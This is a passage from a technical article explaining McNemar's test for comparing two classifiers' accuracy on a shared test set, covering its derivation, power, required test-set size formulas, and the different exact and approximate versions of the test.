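# Statistical power of McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on the same test set

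## Two models, one test set: what McNemar's test asks and what power means

McNemar's test is a statistical test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Machine-learning researchers use it to decide whether two classifiers tested on the same items differ in accuracy by more than luck would explain. The outcomes are paired because each item is marked right or wrong for both models. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a stated size. A comparison with low power will often find no difference even when one model is better, so it is best to calculate the power before running the comparison.

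The test comes from Quinn McNemar (1947), whose *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* gave two formulas for judging the difference between two correlated percentages, such as those obtained when the same people answer two questions. Comparing two classifiers on the same test set is the same problem, with classifiers in place of questions and test items in place of people.

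### The two-by-two table

Call one classifier the new model and the other the old model. Every test item lands in one of four cells:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | both right | only the new model right (b) |
| New model wrong | only the old model right (c) | both wrong |

Discordant items are those that exactly one model gets right. Of these, the new model gets b right and the old model gets c right. The items both models get right add equally to both accuracies, so the observed accuracy difference, new minus old, is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of test items.

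So the two accuracies pin down b − c. They leave b + c open, and it can vary a lot. Suppose the new model gets 80 of 100 items right and the old model gets 70. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | Models that mostly agree | Models that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 69 | 55 |
| Only the new model right (b) | 11 | 25 |
| Only the old model right (c) | 1 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 19 | 5 |
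| Discordant items (b + c) | 12 | 40 |

A leaderboard would show 80 percent against 70 percent in both cases. But an 11-to-1 split among the examples that only one model gets right is hard to attribute to chance, while chance could plausibly produce a 25-to-15 split.

### From discordant items to a p-value

The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally accurate. The true accuracy difference equals the chance that an item falls in the only-new cell minus the chance that it falls in the only-old cell, so equal accuracy means that these two chances are equal. Each discordant item then behaves like the toss of a fair coin, with heads if the new model got it right and tails if the old one did. In b + c tosses of a fair coin the expected number of heads is (b + c)/2 and the variance is (b + c)/4. Measured in standard deviations, the distance of b from its expected value is

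$$z = \frac{b - (b+c)/2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and the square of this is McNemar's statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the null hypothesis holds and b + c is reasonably large, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Such a variable exceeds 3.84 (1.96 squared) 5 percent of the time, so a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level.

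For the models that often disagree, the statistic is (25 − 15)²/40 = 2.5, so z is 1.58. A standard normal variable lands at least that far from zero, in one direction or the other, with probability 0.114. That is the p-value: the chance, if the models were equally accurate, of a split at least this lopsided. It is above 0.05, and the comparison fails to show a difference. For the models that mostly agree, the statistic is (11 − 1)²/12 = 8.3 and the p-value is 0.004. (With only 12 discordant items the chi-squared approximation is crude, and exact versions of the test exist for such counts; the exact p-value here is 0.006, so the verdict stands.)

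An analyst who has only the two accuracies, and treats them as if they came from separate samples of 100 items, gets z = 1.63 and a p-value of 0.10 in both cases. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) makes the same point with a similar pair of tables. For the models that often disagree, the unpaired result is close to McNemar's because their errors are nearly independent. Two models with these accuracies and independent errors would both be right on about 56 items, and these are both right on 55. For the models that mostly agree, the unpaired calculation misses a clear difference. Real models tend to get the same items wrong, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free".

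### Why items on which the models agree drop out

An item that both models get right, or both get wrong, changes both accuracies by the same amount, so it gives no evidence about which is higher. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. Under the null hypothesis, either model is equally likely to be the correct one on each of these items.

Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives an example with a test set of 10,000 items on which two models score 99.7 and 99.6 percent. For discordant counts of 11 to 1 and of 25 to 15, the test statistics are 8.3 and 2.5, the same as for the 100 items above. The thousands of extra items on which the models agree don't affect the test. They do affect the estimated improvement in accuracy, (b − c)/n, which the p-value doesn't measure. This estimate is 10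 percentage points on 100 items and 0.1 points on 10,000.

The effective sample size of a comparison is therefore b + c. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a 2026 audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, reports that supplying a model with extra evidence changed whether its answer was right on only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of questions, far fewer than changing the choice of video frames did. It therefore concludes that, on the same number of questions, a gain of 3.0 points from extra evidence was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from frame selection.

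McNemar's test only tests whether the two models differ in accuracy. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which cites Dietterich for the test, takes a significant result to indicate that the models "differ in their prediction patterns". That is true but imprecise, because models can also have different prediction patterns without a significant result. For example, if each of two models is correct on 200 of 1,000 items that the other gets wrong (b = c = 200), they disagree on 40 percent of the items, but McNemar's statistic is exactly zero.

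### Which items, and which models, the conclusion covers

We don't need a statistical test to say that the new model got ten more of these 100 items right, but we do need one to make a claim about items beyond these 100. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, states that the items must be treated as an independent sample from a larger population, because otherwise the gap is a fixed quantity and there is no hypothesis to test. Miller describes this population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

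*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions. McNemar's test is a test for a difference in generalized accuracy. Below, the accuracy difference Δ is the new model's true accuracy minus the old model's on that population.

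Few test sets are close to a random sample. Their makers collect, write and filter items, so the population is best understood as the items that the same procedure might have produced. A significant result on school mathematics questions therefore supports a claim about similar questions, but hardly any claim about mathematics in general. The independence assumption can also fail, for instance when developers have tuned a model against the same test set that is later used to evaluate it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that such dependence does not always invalidate the inference from test error to expected error, though it can widen the error bounds and so increase the number of items needed.

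The other limit is that the test compares two particular trained models. Dietterich distinguishes choosing a classifier from choosing a learning algorithm. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs the best classifier it can find to build into the instrument. A company that sells a mail program which learns to filter junk for each user needs the best learning algorithm, because the program will train a new filter for every customer. McNemar's test on a separate test set directly addresses the first company's question, which is which of two trained models is more accurate on new items. It addresses the second company's question only if another training run would give much the same models, since the test does not measure variation between training runs.

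Dietterich still recommended McNemar's test for comparing algorithms that can be run only once. In simulations and in experiments with real learners, he compared how often five tests declared a difference between two equally accurate algorithms. For a single run, only McNemar's test had an acceptable rate of these errors. When ten runs were practical, he preferred his own test, based on five rounds of twofold cross-validation, which was slightly more powerful and captured the effect of the training data. He called these conclusions tentative because the experiments with real learners covered two algorithms and three data sets. The single-run condition fits present-day language models well, because hardly anyone can train one ten times for a comparison.

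### False alarms, misses and power

Declaring a difference when there is none is a false alarm, or Type I error. Failing to declare a difference that exists is a miss, or Type II error. The significance level α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. The threshold of 3.84 sets it at about 0.05 for a test set of any reasonable size. For a given α, the chance of a miss depends on how large the true difference is, how many items there are and how often the models agree. Power is one minus the chance of a miss.

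*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with people choosing between two dialogue systems. Suppose 65 percent of the population prefers system B. More than 80 percent of samples of 100 people will show a significant preference, but only about 30 percent of samples of 25 will, so the smaller study will usually miss a real preference.

The same arithmetic applies to McNemar's test, with discordant items in place of people. Suppose the models disagree on 10 percent of items, and the new model is right on 65 percent of those. Then the new model alone is right on 6.5 percent of all items, the old model alone on 3.5 percent, and Δ is 3 points. A test set of 1,000 items yields about 100 discordant items and power above 80 percent. A test set of 250 yields about 25 and power of roughly 30 percent.

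The required test-set size, N*, is the number of items needed to detect a stated difference with the planned power. The minimum detectable effect, or MDE, is the smallest true accuracy difference that a given test set detects with the planned power. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) lists the sample sizes for testing whether a proportion differs from one half, which is the coin-toss problem again. With α at 0.05 and 80 percent power, detecting a true split of 65 to 35 takes 85 observations. At 10 percent disagreement, 85 discordant items means about 850 test items, so N* for a 3-point difference is about 850, and the MDE of an 850-item test set is about 3 points. Detecting a split of 55 to 45 takes 783 observations. At the same disagreement rate, this corresponds to a 1-point difference and nearly 8,000 test items, about nine times as many as for the 3-point difference.

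A test can detect differences smaller than its MDE, but with less power. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* describes these smaller effects as "not undetectable, only more often missed than found", which is slightly too pessimistic. Under the normal approximation, power is 80 percent at the MDE and falls to 50 percent only when the true difference is about 70 percent of the MDE. An 850-item test set with an MDE of 3 points would still detect a 2.1-point difference about half the time.

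### Where 0.05 and 80 percent come from

Both numbers are conventions. Cohen describes α as "a policy" and attributes the usual 0.05 to the legacy of the statistician Ronald Fisher. The concept of power goes back to work by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in 1928 and 1933, but the figure of 80 percent is Cohen's own, and he presents it as "a convention proposed for general use". He reasoned that much lower power would make the risk of a miss too great, and much higher power would usually require more subjects than a researcher had the resources to recruit. Together the two conventions allow a 20 percent chance of a miss and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. This four-to-one ratio treats a false alarm as the more serious error, a judgement that came from psychology, where every extra observation may mean recruiting another person. The seriousness of each error and the difficulty of collecting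 more data may be quite different for someone comparing two models.

Cohen campaigned against the neglect of statistical power. His 1962 review of a year's articles in a psychology journal found an average power of 0.48 to detect medium-sized effects, or about an even chance. Thirty years on, he reported that later reviews had shown hardly any improvement.

Card and colleagues found similar neglect in natural language processing, where researchers routinely reported improvements of a point or less without checking whether their test sets could detect them. Their 2020 paper applied power analysis to these accuracy comparisons. For McNemar's test, the analysis requires the number of items and two assumptions about the models: the accuracy difference Δ, and the agreement rate P_a, the expected share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Together, Δ and P_a determine the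 probabilities of the two discordant cells, from which the rest of the calculation follows.

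## Calculating the required test-set size from agreement and accuracy difference

The disagreement rate d is the combined probability of the two discordant cells, and the accuracy difference Δ is the probability that only the new model is right minus the probability that only the old one is. Knowing their sum and their difference, we can solve for each:

$$P(\text{only new right}) = \frac{d+\Delta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{only old right}) = \frac{d-\Delta}{2}$$

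Card and colleagues work through a case in which the models agree on 90 percent of items and the new model is 2 points more accurate. Then d is 0.10, with only the new model correct on 6 percent of items and only the other model correct on 4 percent.

### From the two cells to the power

Each item scores +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 if they agree. The average score over the test set is the observed accuracy difference, (b − c)/n. A single score has mean Δ. The squared score is 1 on a discordant item and 0 otherwise, so its mean is d, and the variance of a score is d − Δ². Over n independent items, the observed difference therefore has mean Δ and variance (d − Δ²)/n, and is approximately normal for large n.

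The test declares a difference when |b − c|/√(b + c) exceeds z_α/2, which is 1.96 for α = 0.05. In a large test set b + c will be close to its expected value, nd. Putting nd in its place and dividing by n, the observed difference has to be larger than

$$z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d/n}$$

When two classifiers disagree on 10 percent of items, their observed accuracy difference must be at least 2.8 points on 500 items, or 1.4 points on 2,000, to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true difference is 2 points, a test on 500 items is significant only when chance inflates the observed difference by 40 percent or more.

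Power is the probability that the observed difference lands beyond the threshold:

$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left[\frac{|\Delta|\sqrt{n} - z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}}\right]$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For d = 0.10 and Δ = 0.02 the formula gives 29 percent on 500 items and 81 percent on 2,000. Card and colleagues simulated the same case and found about 25 percent and nearly 80 percent. (Simulated power depends on which version of McNemar's test one simulates, which is the subject of the next section.)

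The formula omits the probability of a significant result that favors the less accurate classifier. Zarathu's published R code for this calculation adds it as a second term, but it is only about 0.04 percent in the 500-item example. The term matters when the true difference is close to zero, because power then approaches the 5 percent false-alarm rate, split evenly between the two directions.

### The required number of items

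For a power of 1 − β, the expression in the square brackets must equal z_β, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability β. For 80 percent power this is 0.84. Solving for n gives the required test-set size:

$$N^* = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_\beta\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With d = 0.10 and Δ = 0.02, the two terms in the numerator are 1.96 × 0.3162 = 0.620 and 0.842 × 0.3156 = 0.266. Their sum is 0.885, its square is 0.784, and dividing by Δ² = 0.0004 gives 1,960 items. On average, a test set of that size contains 118 items that only the new model gets right and 78 that only the old one gets right.

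Zarathu and the documentation of the statistics package SAS both credit this formula to R. J. Connor's 1987 paper on sample sizes for paired proportions. It had a forerunner in a 1968 paper by Miettinen, whose formula Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, write out for psychologists who run listening experiments. In the notation used here, and for a two-sided test, Miettinen's version is

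$$N = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_\beta\sqrt{d-\Delta^2/d}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The only change is in the variance under the second square root. Lachin's *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* (1992) identifies this variance as the main difference between the published formulas. Miettinen's variance treats the number of discordant items as fixed at nd, while Connor's allows it to vary between test sets. The true variance lies between the two, because the test divides by √(b + c), which absorbs part of that variation. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which is about comparing two medical tests on the same patients, uses a refined formula that it also credits to Miettinen. Its variance works out as three quarters of Miettinen's simpler one plus one quarter of Connor's.

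For d = 0.10 and Δ = 0.02, the three formulas give 1,939, 1,944 and 1,960 items, a spread of about 1 percent. For a 3-point difference at the same disagreement rate, Connor's formula gives 870 items. The previous section's figure of 850 came from dividing Cohen's 85 coin tosses by the disagreement rate, and it corresponds to Miettinen's formula.

The choice of method matters more when nearly all the disagreements favour one model. Düvel and Kopiez compare four methods for a one-sided test with 80 percent power and 20 percent disagreement. If the discordant items split 3 to 2, the methods give between 763 and 814 pairs. If they split 5 to 1, the range is 59 to 75, so the largest figure is a quarter above the smallest. In both cases Miettinen's formula gives the smallest number and an exact calculation the largest. The SAS documentation describes Miettinen's approximation as slightly more accurate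 in general but liable to underestimate the sample size. Düvel and Kopiez advise planning for the higher figure. When a test set needs a thousand items anyway, the extra ones add little work, so Connor's formula is a sensible default.

### How the number scales

When Δ² is much smaller than d, the two square roots are nearly equal and the formula collapses to

$$N^* \approx (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{d}{\Delta^2} = 7.85\,\frac{d}{\Delta^2}$$

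This shortcut overshoots Connor's formula by only two or three items, almost regardless of d and Δ. It also makes clear that halving the difference to detect quadruples the required number of items, while halving the disagreement rate halves that number. The table gives Connor's N*, rounded up, for 80 percent power at α = 0.05.

| Disagreement rate d | Δ = 1 point | Δ = 2 points | Δ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
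| 5% | 3,923 | 979 | 155 |
| 10% | 7,847 | 1,960 | 312 |
| 20% | 15,696 | 3,923 | 626 |
| 40% | 31,394 | 7,847 | 1,254 |

Under the approximation, power depends only on |Δ|√(n/d), which must reach 2.80 for 80 percent power. In Card and colleagues' example, a 500-item test set is too small, and they name three changes that would each fix this: 2,000 items, a true improvement of 4 points, or agreement on 97.5 percent of items. Each change doubles |Δ|√(n/d) from 1.41 to 2.83, and the formula then gives 81 percent power.

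The required test-set size can depend more on how often two classifiers disagree than on the difference in their accuracy. Kotawala computed required sizes from the observed counts for neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions. Calme-3.1-78b led CalmeRys-78B-Orpo by 1.73 points. They disagreed on only 3 percent of questions, of which Calme-3.1-78b answered 284 correctly and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo 76, and the required size was 778 questions. Reflection-70B led Arcee-Blitz by slightly more, 1.88 points, but they disagreed on 26 percent of questions, which split 1,680 to 1,454. The required size was 5,787 questions, more than seven times as many.

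Kotawala also checked whether the calculated sizes give the intended power on real predictions. For three pairs of models with accuracy gaps of 6 to 10 points, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of N* items from the models' recorded answers and ran McNemar's test on each. The share of significant results was 80 to 83 percent. With 20 percent fewer items it was 69 to 72 percent, and with 20 percent more it was 88 to 89 percent. All of these are close to what the normal approximation predicts (71 and 87 percent for the smaller and larger samples). The check covers only fairly large gaps, and it treats the observed disagreement and accuracy difference as the true values, which someone planning a test set can't do.

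### The smallest difference a given test set can detect

Often the test set already exists, and the question is what it can detect. Turning the shortcut around gives the minimum detectable effect:

$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.80\,\sqrt{d/n}$$

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* contains a typical case. On 200 questions, one method of choosing video frames was right and uniform sampling wrong on 22, and the reverse was true on 15. So d is 37/200 = 0.185, and the MDE is 2.80 × √(0.185/200), or 8.5 points, which matches the paper's figure. With a true advantage of that size, the expected lead would be 17 questions, compared with the observed lead of 7.

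The shortcut fails when the test set will contain few discordant items. If two models disagree on 5 percent of items and the test set has 100 items, the shortcut gives an MDE of 6.3 points. But models that disagree on 5 percent of items can't differ in accuracy by more than 5 points, so the test can't reach 80 percent power for any possible difference. This happens whenever nd, the expected number of discordant items, is below 7.85. A planner should therefore calculate nd before trusting the MDE. An MDE above d means the test set is too small to detect any possible difference with 80 percent power.

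Near that limit the formula is still crude, because the normal approximation is inaccurate when there are only a handful of discordant items. The extreme case in the table is d and Δ both at 5 percent, where the new model wins every discordant item. Then c is zero and McNemar's statistic equals b, which passes 3.84 once there are four discordant items. The formula gives 155 items for 80 percent power, but the test's power with 155 items is 95 percent, the chance that at least four are discordant. The exact version of the test requires six discordant items, and its power on the same 155 items is 79 percent. With so few discordant items, power depends heavily on the version of the test, so a planner should calculate it exactly or by simulation.

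### What the two accuracies allow

A planner can't combine any disagreement rate with any pair of accuracies. Neither discordant cell can have a negative probability, so |Δ| can't exceed d. The accuracies p_A and p_B also set an upper limit. If the models are both right on a share r of items, then d = p_A + p_B − 2r. The overlap r can be no larger than the lower of the two accuracies and no smaller than either zero or p_A + p_B − 1. This gives

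$$|p_A - p_B| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(p_A+p_B,\; 2-p_A-p_B)$$

If the new model is 90 percent accurate and the old one 88 percent, then d, the share of test examples that exactly one of them classifies correctly, must be between 2 and 22 percent. The required test set is about eleven times larger at the top of that range than at the bottom, even though the accuracies on the leaderboard are the same.

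| Disagreement rate | Discordant items per 1,000 (new : old) | What it means | N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 : 0 | The new model gets right everything the old one does | 391 |
| 5% | 35 : 15 | Errors overlap heavily | 979 |
| 19.6% | 108 : 88 | Errors are independent | 3,844 |
| 22% | 120 : 100 | The models never fail on the same item | 4,315 |

The 2 percent row is a limiting case with only about eight discordant items expected, so its N* is rough.

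If the two models' errors are independent, both are right on 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2 percent of items, and d is 0.90 + 0.88 − 2 × 0.792 = 0.196. *Blinded sample size re-estimation* uses the value of d under independence as the upper limit on disagreement, which assumes that the two medical tests being compared are not negatively related. As the last row shows, d can be higher if the models make mistakes on the same items less often than they would by chance.

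Testing both models on the same items makes the estimated accuracy difference more precise when the models tend to fail on the same items. A test set that happens to contain many hard items then lowers both accuracies, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this shared error. If the models' errors are independent, pairing gives no such gain. The variance of the per-item difference is the sum of the two models' variances, 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1956, the same as if each model had been tested on its own separate set. The paired test therefore needs about 3,840 items, the same number that separate test sets would need for each model.

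Even then, pairing halves the number of distinct items needed, from 7,680 to 3,840, although the models produce the same number of answers in both designs. This matters a good deal if writing and labelling items is the main expense.

### Correlation in place of disagreement

Many power calculators ask for ρ, the correlation between the two models' right-or-wrong scores, in place of the disagreement rate. The two carry the same information once the accuracies are fixed. The variance of the difference is

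$$d - \Delta^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

and solving for ρ gives

$$\rho = \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) + \Delta^2 - d}{2\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

For accuracies of 90 and 88 percent, a disagreement rate of 5 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between the classifiers' errors.

The manual page for Stata's *power pairedproportions* command, which accepts either form of input, shows how much the correlation affects power. Its example is a survey of 100 people about their votes in two elections, in which support for one party drops from 53 to 43 percent. Power is 35 percent if the correlation between the two votes is 0.2, 51 percent if it is 0.5, and 87 percent if it is 0.8. For a correlation of 0.8, Stata and Connor's formula both give a required sample size of 82 people.

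The limits on d also limit ρ. Kotawala writes out the limits on ρ, which for accuracies of 90 and 88 percent confine it to between −0.12 and 0.90. A correlation of 0.95 would mean that the models disagree on 1.1 percent of items while their accuracies differ by 2 points, which is impossible. A calculator that does not check these limits would still return a sample size, but it would be too small.

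A correlation is also harder to reuse on a different test set. For two models of nearly equal accuracy p, d is approximately 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the models disagree on 25 percent of items if both are at 50 percent accuracy, but on only 9 percent if both are at 90 percent. The required size for detecting the same accuracy difference is almost three times as large in the first case. Someone who has both models' answers can count the disagreements and does not need ρ. A later section covers where to find a value of d before running the new model.

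### Starting from an unpaired calculator

The standard two-sample calculation assumes that each model answers its own items. The number of items per model is

$$n_{\text{unpaired}} = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{\Delta^2}$$

When the accuracies are close, the paired size is this number multiplied by (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 halves the required test set, and a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to a fifth. Pairing also reduces the smallest difference a test can detect. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test with 8,862 questions, Card and colleagues estimated in 2020 that an unpaired test could detect a difference of 1.18 points from the best model of the time, and a paired test 0.56 points. An unpaired test would have needed about four and a half times as many questions per model to detect the smaller difference.

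Multiplying by (1 − ρ) is a legitimate shortcut, but only if the starting number is the right one. Kotawala's example has accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.30. The variance of the difference is 0.2275 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.30 × 0.2337 = 0.3273, and 7.85 × 0.3273/0.05² gives 1,028 items. (Connor's formula, which uses the slightly larger d for the threshold, gives 1,034.)

Many calculators instead use Cohen's effect size for proportions, h = 2 arcsin√p_A − 2 arcsin√p_B, which is 0.103 here. Dividing 7.85 by h² gives 736, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives 515, half the correct test-set size. With 515 items, the test would have about 51 percent power instead of the expected 80 percent.

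The missing factor of two comes from the variance. For accuracies close to p, h² is approximately Δ²/(p(1 − p)), so 7.85/h² is approximately 7.85 × p(1 − p)/Δ². This includes the variance of only one model's score, so it gives the sample size for comparing a single model with a fixed, known accuracy. When two models are compared, both scores vary, so the calculation starts from 2 × 7.85/h², or 1,471 items per model. Multiplying 1,471 by 0.70 gives 1,030, which agrees with the direct calculation to within two items.

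Kotawala lists what five calculators give for this example:

| Calculator | Per-model size, as Kotawala lists it | Multiplied by 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook | 736 | 515 |
| G*Power 3.1 | 736 | 515 |
| *pwr* package for R | 736 | 515 |
| *statsmodels* package for Python | 1,471 | 1,030 |
| Kotawala's own *llm-power* | (computes the paired size directly) | 1,028 |

It is doubtful that the first three rows describe the tools correctly. Two separate groups of 736 items have only about 51 percent power to tell 65 from 60 percent. For 80 percent power, a two-sample calculator should return 1,471 per group, as *statsmodels* does. The arithmetic of the mistake is correct, but only someone who starts from 7.85/h² would make it. If a calculator returns about 1,471 per model for 65 and 60 percent at its default settings, multiplying its result by (1 − ρ) is safe.

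Kotawala proves that the mistaken size stays very close to half the correct one for small differences, and bounds the deviation. In this example the ratio stays within 0.05 of one half, to leading order, until the accuracies are about 43 points apart. Across 40 real comparisons between models, the ratio was between 0.49 and 0.56. For a 15-point gap the error would rarely change a decision, since a typical test set is far larger than either size. The error matters in close comparisons, where a test set may be larger than the mistaken size but smaller than the correct one. Kotawala leaves open whether published evaluations have made the mistake.

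### Whether Miller's formula is paired

Kotawala's paper also contrasts its paired formula with one from Miller, which it describes as unpaired. That description is wrong. Miller's formula for the required number of questions is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\Delta^2}$$

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on a question varies from one attempt to the next, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers sampled per question. The term ω² is the variance of x_A − x_B, where x_A and x_B are the models' expected scores on a question. Miller writes it out as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance term is what makes a formula paired, and Miller introduces the formula with the words "We assume a paired analysis". With one answer per question and right-or-wrong scoring, the numerator of the fraction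 adds up to d − Δ², and the formula is identical to Kotawala's. (Sampling several answers per question is a topic for a later section.)

Kotawala compared every pair of five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, for a total of 40 comparisons. The paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer items than "Miller's", with savings from 1.33-fold to 5.39-fold. These savings match 1/(1 − ρ) almost exactly, which is the saving expected over Miller's formula with the covariance set to zero. The median of 2.15 is therefore a good estimate of what pairing saves for models of this kind, and it implies a typical correlation of a little over 0.5. Miller's method already includes this saving, so the 2.15 is not an improvement on it.

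Miller's worked example needs a correction, though. Miller assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no variation between attempts. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Miller gives 1/9, which would correspond to a correlation of one third. With 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller uses this figure to suggest that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. With 1/12, it takes 727. The example also uses scores graded between 0 and 1. If answers were marked right or wrong instead, 727 questions would be enough to detect a 3-point difference only if the models disagreed on no more than about 8.4 percent of them.

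## Choosing the version of the test and simulating its power

The closed formula for the required test-set size assumes that the researcher will compare z with a normal curve. Other versions of McNemar's test compute the p-value differently from the same counts, so they need different numbers of items for the same power. The choice of version changes power by a percentage point or two when there are hundreds of discordant items, but it can determine whether a result is significant when there are fewer than ten.

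### Five ways to turn two counts into a p-value

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) work through a small medical example in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. Doctors checked 21 children for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had the condition only before the transplant, and seven had it only after. If we treat the children as test items and the two examinations as models, b is 7, c is 1 and n is 21.

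The asymptotic test is the version used so far. Its statistic, z = (b − c)/√(b + c), is 6/√8 = 2.12, which gives a p-value of 0.034.

The continuity-corrected test, which A. L. Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the difference first:

$$z = \frac{|b-c|-1}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The discordant counts are whole numbers, but the normal distribution is continuous. Subtracting 1 from the absolute difference between the counts brings the normal tail probability closer to the binomial one. Here, the correction lowers z to 5/√8 = 1.77 and raises the p-value to 0.077.

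The exact conditional test does without the normal curve. It takes the number of discordant items as given and adds up fair-coin probabilities:

$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Of the 256 possible sequences of eight fair coin tosses, 1 has no tails and 8 have exactly one, so the probability of at most one tail is 9/256 = 0.035. Doubling this to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.070. When b = c, the p-value is 1.

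The mid-p test starts from the exact p-value, which counts the observed outcome in full, and removes half of that outcome's probability from each tail of the distribution. The chance of exactly one tail in eight coin tosses is 8/256 = 0.031, so the mid-p-value is 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039.

The exact unconditional test, from a 1991 paper by Samy Suissa and Jonathan Shuster, treats the number of discordant items as random instead of fixing it at the observed eight. For each possible number, it computes the chance of a z of at least 2.12 in either direction, which is 0.070 with eight discordant items, 0.039 with nine, 0.021 with ten and 0.012 with eleven. It then averages these chances, weighting each by the probability of getting that number of discordant items among the 21. Those probabilities depend on the unknown disagreement rate d, so the test uses the value of d that gives the largest average.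 For the 21 children, that average is 0.035.

Fagerland and colleagues give all five p-values for this example and for a trial with 161 cancer patients, in which 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other.

| Version | 7 against 1, n = 21 | 16 against 6, n = 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.077 | 0.055 |
| Exact conditional | 0.070 | 0.053 |
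| Mid-p | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Exact unconditional | 0.035 | 0.034 |

In both data sets, the corrected and exact conditional tests give p-values above 0.05, while the other three versions give p-values below it. The larger trial has nearly eight times as many subjects, but only 22 of them are discordant, so the choice of version still affects whether the result is significant.

### How often each version raises a false alarm

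To compare the versions, Fagerland and colleagues constructed 9,595 scenarios in which the null hypothesis is true. They combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, five strengths of association between the paired outcomes, and 101 values for the success rate that both members of a pair share. For each scenario, they calculated each version's false-alarm rate without simulation noise by adding up the probabilities of all possible tables that the version would call significant. They also calculated how many pairs each version needs to detect a real difference with 80 percent power.

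| Version | Mean false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs for 80% power, Δ = 15 points | Pairs for 80% power, Δ = 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% | 103 | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0% | 114 | 50 |
| Exact conditional | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 113 | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0% | 104 | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 0% | 106 | 43 |

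When the exact conditional test is run at the 0.05 level, its actual false-alarm rate averages less than 2.5 percent, because the possible p-values are few and far apart. With eight discordant items, an 8-to-0 split has an exact p-value of 0.008 and a 7-to-1 split has 0.070, so only the 8-to-0 split is significant and the actual false-alarm rate is 0.8 percent. The lower rate reduces power, and at a 15-point difference the exact test needs about ten more pairs than the asymptotic one.

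The asymptotic test's type I error rate often exceeds 5 percent, as it did in 52 percent of the scenarios with 65 to 100 pairs, but never by much. The mid-p test's rate did not exceed 5 percent in any scenario. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p or exact unconditional test for general use, and the asymptotic test for anyone who can accept small, frequent excesses. They advise against the exact conditional and continuity-corrected tests "in any situation".

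The table's averages give success rates close to 0 or 100 percent the same weight as any others. Discordant pairs are rare at those rates and every version of the test is conservative, so false-alarm rates in a typical study are probably closer to 5 percent. The numbers of pairs are averages over 15 settings. The study warns against using them to plan a sample size, but they are a fair guide to how much the versions differ.

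### What the choice costs on a larger test set

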